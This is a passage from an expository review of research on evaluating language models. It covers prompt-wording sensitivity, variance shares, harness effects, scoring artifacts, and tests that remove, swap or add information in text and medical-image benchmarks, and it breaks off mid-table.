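The overall mean is 25 minutes. Each trip's mean, 20 or 30, is 5 minutes from the overall mean, so the tasks contribute a variance of 5² = 25. Each wording's mean is 3 minutes from its trip's mean, which contributes 3² = 9. Each answer is 4 minutes from its prompt's mean, which contributes 4² = 16. The total variance is 50, so the task share is 50%, the wording share is 18% and the repeated-run share is 32%.

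These shares depend on how different the tasks are. If the mean for the long trip were 60 minutes instead of 30, the task variance would be 400 and the wording share would fall to about 2%, even though changing the wording would still move the estimate by 6 minutes. Comparing wording shares between models is therefore fair only if the models were given the same tasks.

An experimenter has to estimate each wording's true mean from *n* answers. Each estimate has a random error with variance 16/*n*, so the observed means would differ even if wording had no effect. Across many wordings like these, the variance between the observed means will be about 9 + 16/*n*. With one answer per wording, this is 25, so the wording share appears to be 50% instead of 18%. The variance falls to 13 with four answers per wording and to 9.64 with 25.

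The remedy is to collect several answers to each prompt, estimate the variance between them, and subtract its contribution. Kunievsky and Evans do this by estimating all three variances together. They collected 25 answers per prompt. When they repeated the analysis with five, the average wording share rose only from 15.7% to 15.8%.

Another option is to set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most probable token every time. Repeated answers are then nearly identical, but the model's uncertainty remains. If two answers are almost equally probable, a trivial change of wording can switch the model from one to the other, and the analysis will attribute the whole difference to wording.

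Kunievsky and Evans applied the method to questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many bicycles cross a city's main bridge per hour. They wrote 12 versions of each question, each about different circumstances, and worded each version in ten ways. Five models from Meta's LLaMA and Google's Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, each gave about 354,000 answers. On average across the models, the task share was 38.5%, the wording share 15.7% and the repeated-run share 45.8%.

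The averages hide large differences between questions. One question asked how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events. Under some wordings a model's estimates clustered around 40 hours, while under others many were above 100. The wording share for that question was 69%.

A model can have a low wording share even if it barely responds to the task. On the bicycle question, the smallest model had a wording share of only 4%, but its task share was 3%, because it gave much the same scattered estimates whatever the time of day. Kunievsky and Evans therefore combine the task share *T* with the purity *M* = *T*/(*T* + *W*), where *W* is the wording share, into an index, 2*MT*/(*M* + *T*), which is high only when both are high. For the bicycle trips, *M* is 0.74 and the index is 0.60. The index doesn't measure correctness, so a model that is consistently wrong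 can still score well.

### Models, tasks and harnesses

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software around the model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) separated the variation in scores due to models, tasks and harnesses, which it calls scaffolds. Its main data were 29,923 attempts at tasks from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 harnesses. The same model at two levels of reasoning effort counted as two models.

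They measure how far a ranking of models would hold up with new tasks and new harnesses. If the experiment has *t* tasks and *h* harnesses, the reliability is

reliability = *M*/(*M* + *A*/*t* + *B*/*h* + *E*/(*th*))

Here *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *A* is the variance from models doing well on different tasks, *B* is the variance from models suiting different harnesses, and *E* is the remaining variance. Adding tasks reduces *A*/*t* and *E*/(*th*) but not *B*/*h*. If *M* and *B* are equal and there are two harnesses, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67, however many tasks the benchmark has.

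On the nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular harness, were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994, because differences between harnesses then count as part of what is being measured. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the projected reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75.

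The figures for harnesses are rough because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses. Hardy and colleagues estimate how closely the model rankings from two harnesses match, and the lowest estimate, 0.151, has a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. There were also too few repeated runs to separate run-to-run noise from cases where a particular model does well on a particular task with a particular harness, so *E* includes both.

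### Factual questions and opinions

Wording may matter more when a question has no right answer. In July 2026, Kamal and colleagues compared three sets of factual multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, with three sets of questions about opinions and values, including the World Values Survey. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature zero. They measured consistency, which is the share of a question's variants that receive its most common answer. If four of five variants get the same answer, consistency is 0.8.

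| What changed | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The figures for option order may understate how consistent the models are. Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched new labels to the original options, but not whether they did the same for shuffled options. If they compared answers by letter, a model that picked "Paris" both as option A and as option C would be counted as inconsistent, even though it gave the same answer. Leaving out option order, the averages are 0.910 for factual questions and 0.863 for opinion questions, so the difference between the two types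 is smaller but remains.

The consistency score also counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as much as a move from "agree" to "disagree", so it may exaggerate the instability of opinions. Even so, changing the layout alone lowered the consistency of opinion answers to 0.743. Kamal and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat a model's answer to a single survey prompt as a stable belief.

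### Format, persona and urgency in code generation

Real prompts often combine several instructions about style and format. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of instruction together on HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems with hidden tests. The prompt required code in JSON, in XML or in any format. It described the model as a developer, as a senior developer with 15 years of experience, or not at all. It also asked for thoroughness, described an emergency in which jobs were at risk, or did neither. Together, these options make 27 versions of the prompt. Personas and urgency don't change the programming problem, but JSON and XML add a requirement, so not all the versions are rewordings of the same task.

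| Model | Plain prompt | Worst prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8% | 91.5% |

Jadhav and colleagues report that combining constraints lowered the GPT-4o models' scores. They predicted the score for each combination by adding the separate effects of its three constraints to the score for the unconstrained prompt. For GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the senior persona and the request for thoroughness, the predicted score was 85.4% and the actual score was 73.2%. The difference of 12.2 points is about 20 more failures than predicted in 164 problems.

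With the combination, however, the model solved only one problem fewer than with the plain prompt. Six of the eight full combinations scored higher than the plain prompt on GPT-4o-mini, and one of them reached 84.8%, the model's highest score. The constraints mostly helped, but their gains overlapped, so together they added less than the sum of their separate gains.

The prediction is also sensitive to the plain score, because it equals the sum of the three single-constraint scores minus twice the plain score. If the plain prompt happened to score 3 points too low, all eight predictions would be 6 points too high. On GPT-4o-mini, all eight combinations scored below their predictions, but these results are not eight independent confirmations because every prediction uses the same plain score.

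The significance tests are inconclusive. Jadhav and colleagues compared the best single constraint with the worst combination, and found that GPT-4o-mini scored significantly higher with the emergency alone (82.9%) than with that combination (73.2%, *p* = 0.004). But the model scored 79.3% with JSON alone, which was not significantly better than the worst combination (*p* = 0.076).

The difference between model families is clearer. Scores on the best and worst prompts differed by 13 to 15 points for the GPT-4o models and by 6 to 7 points for the GPT-4.1 models, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions more closely. The GPT-4.1 models also had less room to improve, which may explain part of the difference.

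The reasoning model o3-mini scored 59.8% with the plain prompt and at least 77% with every other prompt. The plain prompt contained only the start of a function and a description of what it should do. It did not ask the model to complete the function. o3-mini may have scored lower because it did not always treat this prompt as a request for a finished function. If so, the 32-point range in its scores mostly measures the effect of an unclear request.

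### A hundred adjectives

In June 2026, *Investigating Linguistic Steering* reported Shapley values for 100 common adjectives inserted into an instruction before the question. The experiment tested five models on 285 MMLU questions, with 200 random combinations of adjectives per question, for a total of 57,000 runs per model. For each question, it fitted a Kernel SHAP regression to the scores, which were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

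In the paper's results for Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, the ten most influential adjectives account for 13.0% of the total absolute effect. They would account for 10% if all the adjectives mattered equally. For Llama-3-70B, the figure is 28.9%, which is a noticeable concentration but far short of the paper's claim that a few "power words" account for most of the effect.

Many of the values may be noise. The regression estimates 100 effects from only 200 right-or-wrong results per question. The paper ranks the adjectives by the mean absolute value of their Shapley values, which is positive even for a word with no effect, because random errors in either direction count as influence. Phi-3 and Llama-3-70B were also tested on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. For each model, the rankings on the two benchmarks were almost uncorrelated (0.002 and 0.019). The paper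 concludes that the influential words depend on the task, but noisy rankings would also be uncorrelated. Repeating the experiment on the same benchmark could separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report a repeat. Noise is less likely to explain the correlation of 0.44 between the rankings for o3 and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models.

A follow-up with five adjectives per model gives better estimates, because five adjectives have only 32 combinations. It tested three versions of the prompt, with the instruction before the question, after it, or written as a persona, such as "an extremely zany expert". "Zany" lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by 0.253, 0.230 and 0.118 in the three versions, respectively. "Sarcastic" lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy by 0.072, 0.255 and 0.136. But in about two fifths of the 25 model-adjective pairs, the persona version reversed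 the sign of the effect. Many of these effects were tiny, and all of o3's were within 0.005 of zero.

### When the answer stays the same but the interactions change

A model can give the same answer to two wordings of a prompt and still respond differently to the words of the question. Qin, Wang and colleagues tested this on 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (August 2026), using multiple-choice questions from ARC and MMLU. They kept the words of the question and options fixed and made minor changes to the surrounding template, such as to its capital letters and separators.

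For each template, they masked every combination of the question's words and recorded the log-odds of the right answer. From these scores they calculated the interaction of each group of words, using the same formula as the Harsanyi dividend, and a related quantity for groups in which any one word is enough to produce the effect. They then compared the larger interactions across templates. In their example, the question was which animal does not lay eggs. When the template changed, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

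Qin and colleagues call an interaction stable if it keeps its sign and its size stays between half and double the original. When the answer changed, fewer than 7% of the larger interactions were stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, most were unstable, and in the individual cases they examined, 60% to 80% were unstable.

The sensitivity score is the average of the ratio of |*a* − *b*| to the mean of |*a*| and |*b*|, where *a* and *b* are the values of the same interaction under two templates. The ratio ranges from 0 to 2 and equals 2 whenever the interaction changes sign. In the example, the pair of words contributes 0.03 and the group of four contributes 2. The models' average scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3.

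Four factors were associated with lower scores: training on instructions, more parameters, solved examples in the prompt, and a dense architecture, in which every parameter takes part in every calculation. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qin and colleagues suggest that the same question may therefore pass through different parameters when the template changes. The four factors mainly stabilized interactions among small numbers of words.

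Interactions among larger groups of words are unstable partly because small changes in many scores can add up to a large one. An interaction among *k* words adds and subtracts 2ᵏ scores. If a new template changed each score by an independent random amount with standard deviation *s*, the interaction would change by about *s* × 2^(*k*/2), which is 4*s* for four words and 32*s* for ten. Most of those scores also come from questions with missing words, so they may be poor evidence of how the model handles the complete question.

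The results show that the model's responses to masked questions depend on the template, but they don't show why the model chose its answer. Qin and colleagues interpret the interactions as the model's internal logic because together they reproduce its score for every masked question. But any table of scores can be written as a sum of such interactions, whatever process produced the scores.

### What newer models and reasoning models show

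Larger models are not always less sensitive to wording. Qin and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with size within each model family. Kunievsky and Evans found that larger models reacted more to both wording and content, while most of the variation in the two smallest models' answers was random. These results are compatible because the first study measures relative changes in interactions, while the second divides the variance of numerical estimates.

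Reasoning models don't follow a single pattern either. The adjectives barely affected o3, but some of them lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy considerably, and o3-mini did badly only with the plain coding prompt. All three models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current reasoning models. But the models in Mohammadi's edit game, which were released in 2026, still changed their choices between flights when only the wording changed.

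### Are the models sensitive, or the scoring?

Hua and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how experimenters score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Common scoring methods compare the probabilities of fixed answers or look for an exact string, so they can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. When another language model judged whether each answer was right, accuracy varied much less between templates and the ranking of the models was more stable.

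Scoring explains some of the variation. Verma's three extractors gave very different accuracies on the same stored responses. Scoring may also explain the effects of "zany" and "sarcastic", if the program that looked for an answer letter failed to find one in playful replies. The results of Qin and colleagues may also reflect the scoring method, because they depend on the probability of one particular token.

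This explanation is less convincing for the estimates in Kunievsky and Evans' experiment. The models gave numbers rather than right or wrong answers, and two people who checked 200 of the extracted numbers judged 94% and 91% of them correct. Errors at that rate could add some variation, but they are unlikely to explain why the typical estimate for the same task ranged from about 40 hours to more than 60 depending on the wording. In the Kamal experiment, answers also changed under a fixed set of options, which leaves less room for unexpected phrasing.

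A judge model also makes errors, and may accept an answer that a strict program would rightly reject. In some applications, the form of the answer is part of the task. If software needs valid JSON and a new wording makes the model add a sentence before it, the response fails even though the answer is correct. To find how much of the variation comes from the scorer, an experimenter can store the responses and score them both ways. The variation that remains under the more careful scoring comes from the responses.

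## Which changes to the task show what information the model uses?

Rewording a prompt tests whether a model's score stays the same after a change that shouldn't affect it. To find out what information the model uses to get that score, an experimenter has to change the task itself. Such a change can distinguish between two explanations of the model's success if they predict different scores on the changed task.

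Suppose a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, answers the question "Is there pneumonia?" about 100 chest X-rays. Eighty of the patients have pneumonia, and the model gets 80 answers right. It may be using the X-rays, with an accuracy of 80% for patients both with and without pneumonia, or it may be answering yes every time.

| Change to the task | Predicted accuracy if the model reads the X-rays | Predicted accuracy if it always answers yes |
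|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Reworded question | 80% | 80% |
| X-ray of another patient with the same diagnosis | 80% | 80% |
| X-ray of another patient with the opposite diagnosis | 80% | 20% |
| No X-ray | 50% if it guesses at random | 80% |

Swapping in an X-ray with the opposite diagnosis separates the two explanations' predictions by 60 points. Removing the X-ray also separates them, but less clearly, because a model that reads X-rays might guess, refuse to answer or always say no when it doesn't have one.

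Scores between the two predictions are harder to interpret. If the swap gave 50%, the model might be reading half of the X-rays and saying yes to the rest (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50). But the new X-rays might also be harder to read than the old ones.

### Removing information the task needs

If a model still succeeds without information that the task supposedly requires, it must be getting the answer some other way. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) removed the questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks and showed four open models only the answer options. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always picking the most common answer letter. The largest gain in accuracy was 0.33, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

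They then tested three explanations. To check for memorized answers, they showed the question with the correct answer's text in all four positions, so only a model that had memorized the letter could beat chance. The models did so in only one case, and barely. When the models judged each option separately, they scored lower on ARC and MMLU than when they saw all four together, so part of their success came from comparing options. Finally, the models guessed the missing question and then answered the question they had guessed. On ARC, LLaMA-2 chose the right answer this way in 43 cases where one of the options could answer the guessed question, and 42% of those guessed questions matched the meaning of the original.

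Newer models are better at answering multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. Without seeing the questions, GPT-5 got 55.7% of ARC questions right, where random guessing would give about 25%. They also read the reasoning that several models wrote before answering. When a model tried to reconstruct the missing question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly.

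Answering correctly without the question is therefore not always shallow, because working out the question from four scientific statements takes some of the knowledge being tested. However, written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the models could have seen some of the questions in training. Other successes were plainly shallow. One question asked which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the experimenters replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle.

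Testing a model without the question also can't show that it ignores the question when it has one. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored much higher with the question than without it.

### Medical questions without the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied the same design to two medical benchmarks that pair a question with an image. When they removed the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the benchmark named after the journal NEJM and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the one named after JAMA. Many of the questions describe the patient's case in words, so a good doctor might also answer some of them without the image.

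Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered from the text alone. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, against 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer. This low score doesn't show that GPT-4o depends on images more than GPT-5 does, because accuracy after part of the input is removed also depends on how often a model guesses.

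*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) reported that four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. This ratio includes correct guesses. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. If we subtract 20% from both scores to account for guessing, it kept 57%, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

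The result of removing an image also depends on whether the model is told that it is missing. Asadi and colleagues normally asked the question as if the image were there. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Experimenters cannot tell from a model's confidence whether it had a useful image. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026), models' average confidence in their yes-or-no answers was about 0.79 with no image or a black one, and 0.90 with an image chosen at random.

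Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. Without access to the X-rays, it outscored the large multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This proves that the text contains clues to the answers, but it doesn't prove that models without this training use them.

They propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The deletion itself can push accuracy below chance. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero, because the experimenters had already deleted every question it got right. The filtered score is therefore a biased estimate of how well the model uses images.

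Two models with similar scores can depend on the image to very different degrees. *PathoJev* (2026) reports that two pathology models of different sizes scored 94.6% and 95.1% on PathVQA with images. Without images, the smaller model fell to 62.1%, but the larger one fell only to 86.2%.

A change in average accuracy can also hide questions that the model answers correctly only when the image is absent. *JMed48k* (2026), a study of Japanese medical licensing exams, counts these separately by sorting 2,579 questions according to whether the model is right both with and without the image, only with it, only without it, or in neither case.

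### Adding information the task does not need

Adding an irrelevant sentence to a mathematics problem does not change the right answer. A model that works out which quantities matter should therefore score the same, while one that tends to use every number it finds should do worse. Shi and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 with GSM-IC, a set of school problems. They found that irrelevant sentences could lower accuracy substantially, according to *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026).

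*DAGGER* (2026) repeated the test with problems in Bengali. The score of Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion parameters, dropped from 53.7% to 13.0% on one benchmark. Models trained to reason at length did better but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 points. The most harmful additions were quantities belonging to people or things related to the main one. Llama 3 8B lost only 3.2 points on another benchmark, but its score started at 26.4%, so it had less room to fall. These results may not hold for the strongest current models, because the best model in the study had only 8 billion parameters.

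The extra sentence may make the problem harder for people as well as models. Experimenters sometimes make the problem harder on purpose. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), the instructions for generating distracting documents specify text that "makes the problem harder without changing the correct answer". A drop in performance caused by such a document shows a real weakness, but it may come from the length of the text or the difficulty of searching through it rather than from a failure to understand the problem.

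*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) distinguishes between these explanations by testing a second, harmless addition. Suppose the problem is "Ana buys 12 pens and gives 4 away. How many does she have left?" One version adds that 3 of the pens were blue, and the other adds that Ana lives on the 3rd floor. The two sentences are about equally long and contain the same number, and neither changes the answer. If only the sentence about blue pens lowers accuracy, the cause must be how the model interprets it, not its length or the extra number. In the study, padding a problem with a harmless clause lowered accuracy by only 0.004 when the models answered directly and 0.016 when they reasoned first.

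Irrelevant objects in images can have a similar effect. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models, including GPT-5, mentioned the distracting object much more often in wrong answers than in right ones. The paper concludes that reasoning can amplify a distraction. The comparison supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a confusing image could cause both the mention and the wrong answer.

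### Changing the numbers or the rule

A model that has learned a general method should still succeed when the numbers in a task change, but one that has learned only familiar cases should do worse on unfamiliar ones. McCoy and colleagues' shift ciphers are a good test because one simple rule covers every shift. Holtzman and Tan recount that models could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places along the alphabet, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with other shifts.

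This result suggests that the models didn't apply one rule equally well to every shift. They may still have had a general rule that worked more reliably on shifts for which they had seen more examples. The study dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

The same idea works for arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) uses templates to generate many versions of a school problem. But new numbers can change a problem's difficulty as well as its familiarity. Multiplying 17 by 13 is harder than multiplying 12 by 10, even for someone who understands the problem perfectly. One way to check for this is to test the model on the bare calculations too. If its accuracy drops as much from "12 × 10" to "17 × 13" as it does between the two versions of the problem, harder arithmetic could explain the whole drop. If it does both calculations perfectly, the arithmetic is an unlikely cause.

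### Changing one fact so that the right answer changes

Replacing an image, unlike removing it, leaves the model with a complete task but changes the correct answer. Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They concluded that the models rely on shallow associations between images and answers, but acknowledged that the new images may have been harder.

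The numbers also show that GPT-5 was using the images. If it had repeated its old answers, it could have been right after the swap only on the 16.7% of questions it had previously got wrong. So at least 35 of the 51.7 points must come from answers that changed with the image. It used the new images less successfully than the old ones, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show why.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) added the control that this experiment lacks. For each yes-or-no question about a chest X-ray, they replaced the image twice, first with an X-ray for which the right answer was the opposite, then with one for which it was the same. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed after each swap. A perfect reader would change 100% of its answers after the first swap and 0%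 after the second.

| Model | Opposite right answer | Same right answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral changed its answers about equally often after either swap, so its answers depended on the image but not on the condition in question. Without the same-answer swap, its 15.0% would have looked like weak evidence that it could read X-rays. The other three models responded to the condition, but when a swap made their correct answers wrong, they still gave the same answers about half the time.

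Ordinary accuracy did not show these differences. A language model that received no images scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, higher than LLaVA-Med or Mistral. On 452 questions about conditions that were always present, where answering yes every time would have scored 100%, it scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma-4-26B.

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the condition. This changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers. A box of the same size changed 3.0% when it covered a corner of the image and 9.6% when it covered a comparable part of the body, usually the same place on the other side. The marked region mattered more than an arbitrary one. Many answers may have stayed the same because signs of the condition were still visible elsewhere.

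They also compared swapping the X-ray with removing it. When a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray, Gemma usually replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Qwen and MedGemma answered no to every question about whether a condition was present, so some of their answers were still correct, but only because the right answer happened to be no. Those correct answers are little evidence of how the models handle real X-rays.

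### Erased lesions and the newest models

*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, November 2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Software erased a lesion, such as a polyp or a tumour, from each of 219 medical images and filled the gap with plausible tissue. To make a control image, the software erased an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact.

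The models still reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased lesions. A model could lower this figure just by saying no more often, so Gurram also measures how much more often each model denied the lesion or referred the case to a doctor in the erased images than in the control images. The difference would be 100 points for a perfect reader and zero for a model that ignored the image. The nine models scored between 27 and 47 points, so they used the lesion in many cases but far from all.

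The interpretation of these results depends on whether the edits fully removed the lesions. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images were edited, still reported the condition in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. In those cases the edit may have left other signs of disease, so a model that also reported the condition may have been right. The physicians' readings supported the erasures best in colon images, where the commercial models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. The colon result is the strongest part of the evidence, but it comes from a preprint by one researcher, and the physicians read only 32 erased images in all.

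Better performance on this test doesn't guarantee better diagnosis. Gurram also trained a small model on edited images of this kind. The model reported 1% of the erased polyps, but it missed all 48 cases of collapsed lung in a separate set of X-rays, partly because its training data included too few such cases.

### Can changing a prompt count as an experiment?

Holtzman and Tan argue that varying the prompt can test a hypothesis about a language model. The experimenter predicts what will happen when one part of the input changes, and the result can prove the prediction wrong. They also note that researchers can return to the same model and repeat a test with a single detail changed, which is an advantage over studies of people. But they go too far in claiming that language models have no observer effects. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing,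 so a model's behaviour can depend on what the prompt reveals about the test.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's answers, and a common objection is that this makes prompts too unreliable for experiments. Holtzman and Tan reply that this sensitivity makes prompts more useful to science because it helps researchers discover what influences a model. Lin (2027) is more cautious in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. Lin describes a study by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent moral preferences. So a researcher who changes a moral dilemma and sees a different answer can't be sure that the dilemma was the reason.

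Both points are compatible if the experiment includes a matched change that should not affect the score. Any difference that change makes shows how large other differences must be to count as evidence. Reordering the answer options in Gu's 175 questions raised GPT-5's score with images by 4.6 points. Removing the images lowered it by 28.6 points, which is far too much to dismiss as the same kind of variation. Without images, reordering lowered the score by 5.7 points, or 10 questions. Gu and colleagues interpret this fall as evidence of shortcuts, but it could be due to chance, as they suggest the 4.6-point rise may be.

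Two radiologists read a balanced set of 200 cases for Lotfinia and colleagues and scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the models scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The X-rays therefore contained enough information for a much better score than the models achieved. In Gurram's study, the physicians' readings instead cast doubt on the answers that were treated as correct.

### What a removal test adds to a Shapley value

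A removal test compares two of the combinations that a Shapley value averages over, and sometimes that one comparison shows what information the model uses while the average obscures it. In another test on the same 175 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. This gives GPT-5's accuracy for all four combinations of two components, the image and the original wrong options.

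| Wrong options | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 20.0% | 90.9% |
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |

If the reference prompt has irrelevant options and no image, replacing those options with the original ones raises accuracy by 17.7 points. When the image is present, the same replacement lowers accuracy by 24.6 points, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out. The Shapley value of the original options is the average of these two effects, about −3.5 points, which makes the options look unimportant.

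Without the image (left column), GPT-5's accuracy fell to chance when the original wrong options were gone, so its earlier success must have depended on them. Gu and colleagues attribute that success to associations learned in training. GPT-5 might instead have inferred what the image showed from a list of diseases that look alike, just as other models inferred missing questions. Testing it with new, equally plausible wrong options could help distinguish these explanations. Accuracy should stay near 37.7% if GPT-5 was inferring from the list, and fall towards 20% if it had memorized the original options.

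## Does a low score mean that the model cannot do the task?

A model can score badly on a task it can do. It may refuse to answer, as GPT-4o usually did when the medical questions came without their images. A low score can also come from an unclear request, a tight token limit or an extractor that misses correct answers.

A high score has fewer possible explanations than a low one. If a model solves 18 of 20 unfamiliar problems with numerical answers, and the prompt doesn't contain the solutions, it can solve problems of that kind with at least that prompt. If it fails, it might still succeed with a prompt that hasn't been tested.

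Trying more prompts narrows the gap slowly. Suppose that 5% of the prompts an experimenter might write would bring out the ability. The probability that *k* randomly chosen prompts all miss it is 0.95ᵏ, which is 36% for 20 prompts and only falls below 5% at 59 prompts. Even this is optimistic because it assumes that the prompts fail independently, whereas twenty paraphrases of one instruction may all fail for the same reason.

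A wrong answer to a single question is even weaker evidence that a model cannot do the task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that one wrong answer may come from random variation, ambiguous wording or a parsing error, and instead looks for stable patterns across groups of similar questions.

### Would the model succeed if it tried?

On a natural definition, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, meaning the prompt, the sampling settings and the other software around the network. Harding and Sharadin say in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that most practitioners think of capability this way. The definition allows for failures under other conditions, just as someone who can recognize forged vases may fail to do so in bad light. But it also counts accidental successes.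 In one of their examples, the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model correctly replies 57 without adding the numbers.

Harding and Sharadin therefore propose a conditional account. A model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. They call making such an attempt "trying", without claiming that models have intentions.

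They test whether the model is trying to do the task by changing the input. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The reply to the prompt above fails this test because the model would still output 57 if 23 were replaced with 24. To evaluate a model, the experimenter runs many questions under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that fail the test. The experimenter then checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions.

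Discarding outputs in which a model doesn't attempt the task can overstate its ability. If a model attempts 20 questions out of 100 and gets 18 right, its accuracy is 90% on the questions it attempted and 18% overall. The 90% is misleading if the model attempted only the easiest questions, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

Taken literally, the test is also too strict. Models often change a correct answer when only the layout of the prompt changes, and such answers would fail the second part of the test even if the model was doing the task, but unreliably. Comparing how often relevant and irrelevant changes alter the answer would be more useful than a yes-or-no rule. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, and that it may not be possible to tell from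 behaviour alone which explanation of an output is best.

The question is harder when no prompt could get the model to try the task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can do the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible fix from the philosophy of human abilities, which is to require that some action actually available to the model would lead to success.

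### A model that needs a long hint

Suppose a model fails at problems like "A car travels 150 km in 2 hours 30 minutes. What is its average speed?" but solves them when the prompt includes a page-long hint. An experimenter can find out how much of the solution comes from the hint by changing the question and keeping the hint the same. The table shows the answers to expect from a model that relies on the hint.

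| Content of the hint | Distance changed to 180 km (right answer: 72 km/h) | Time changed to 1 hour 15 minutes (right answer: 120 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
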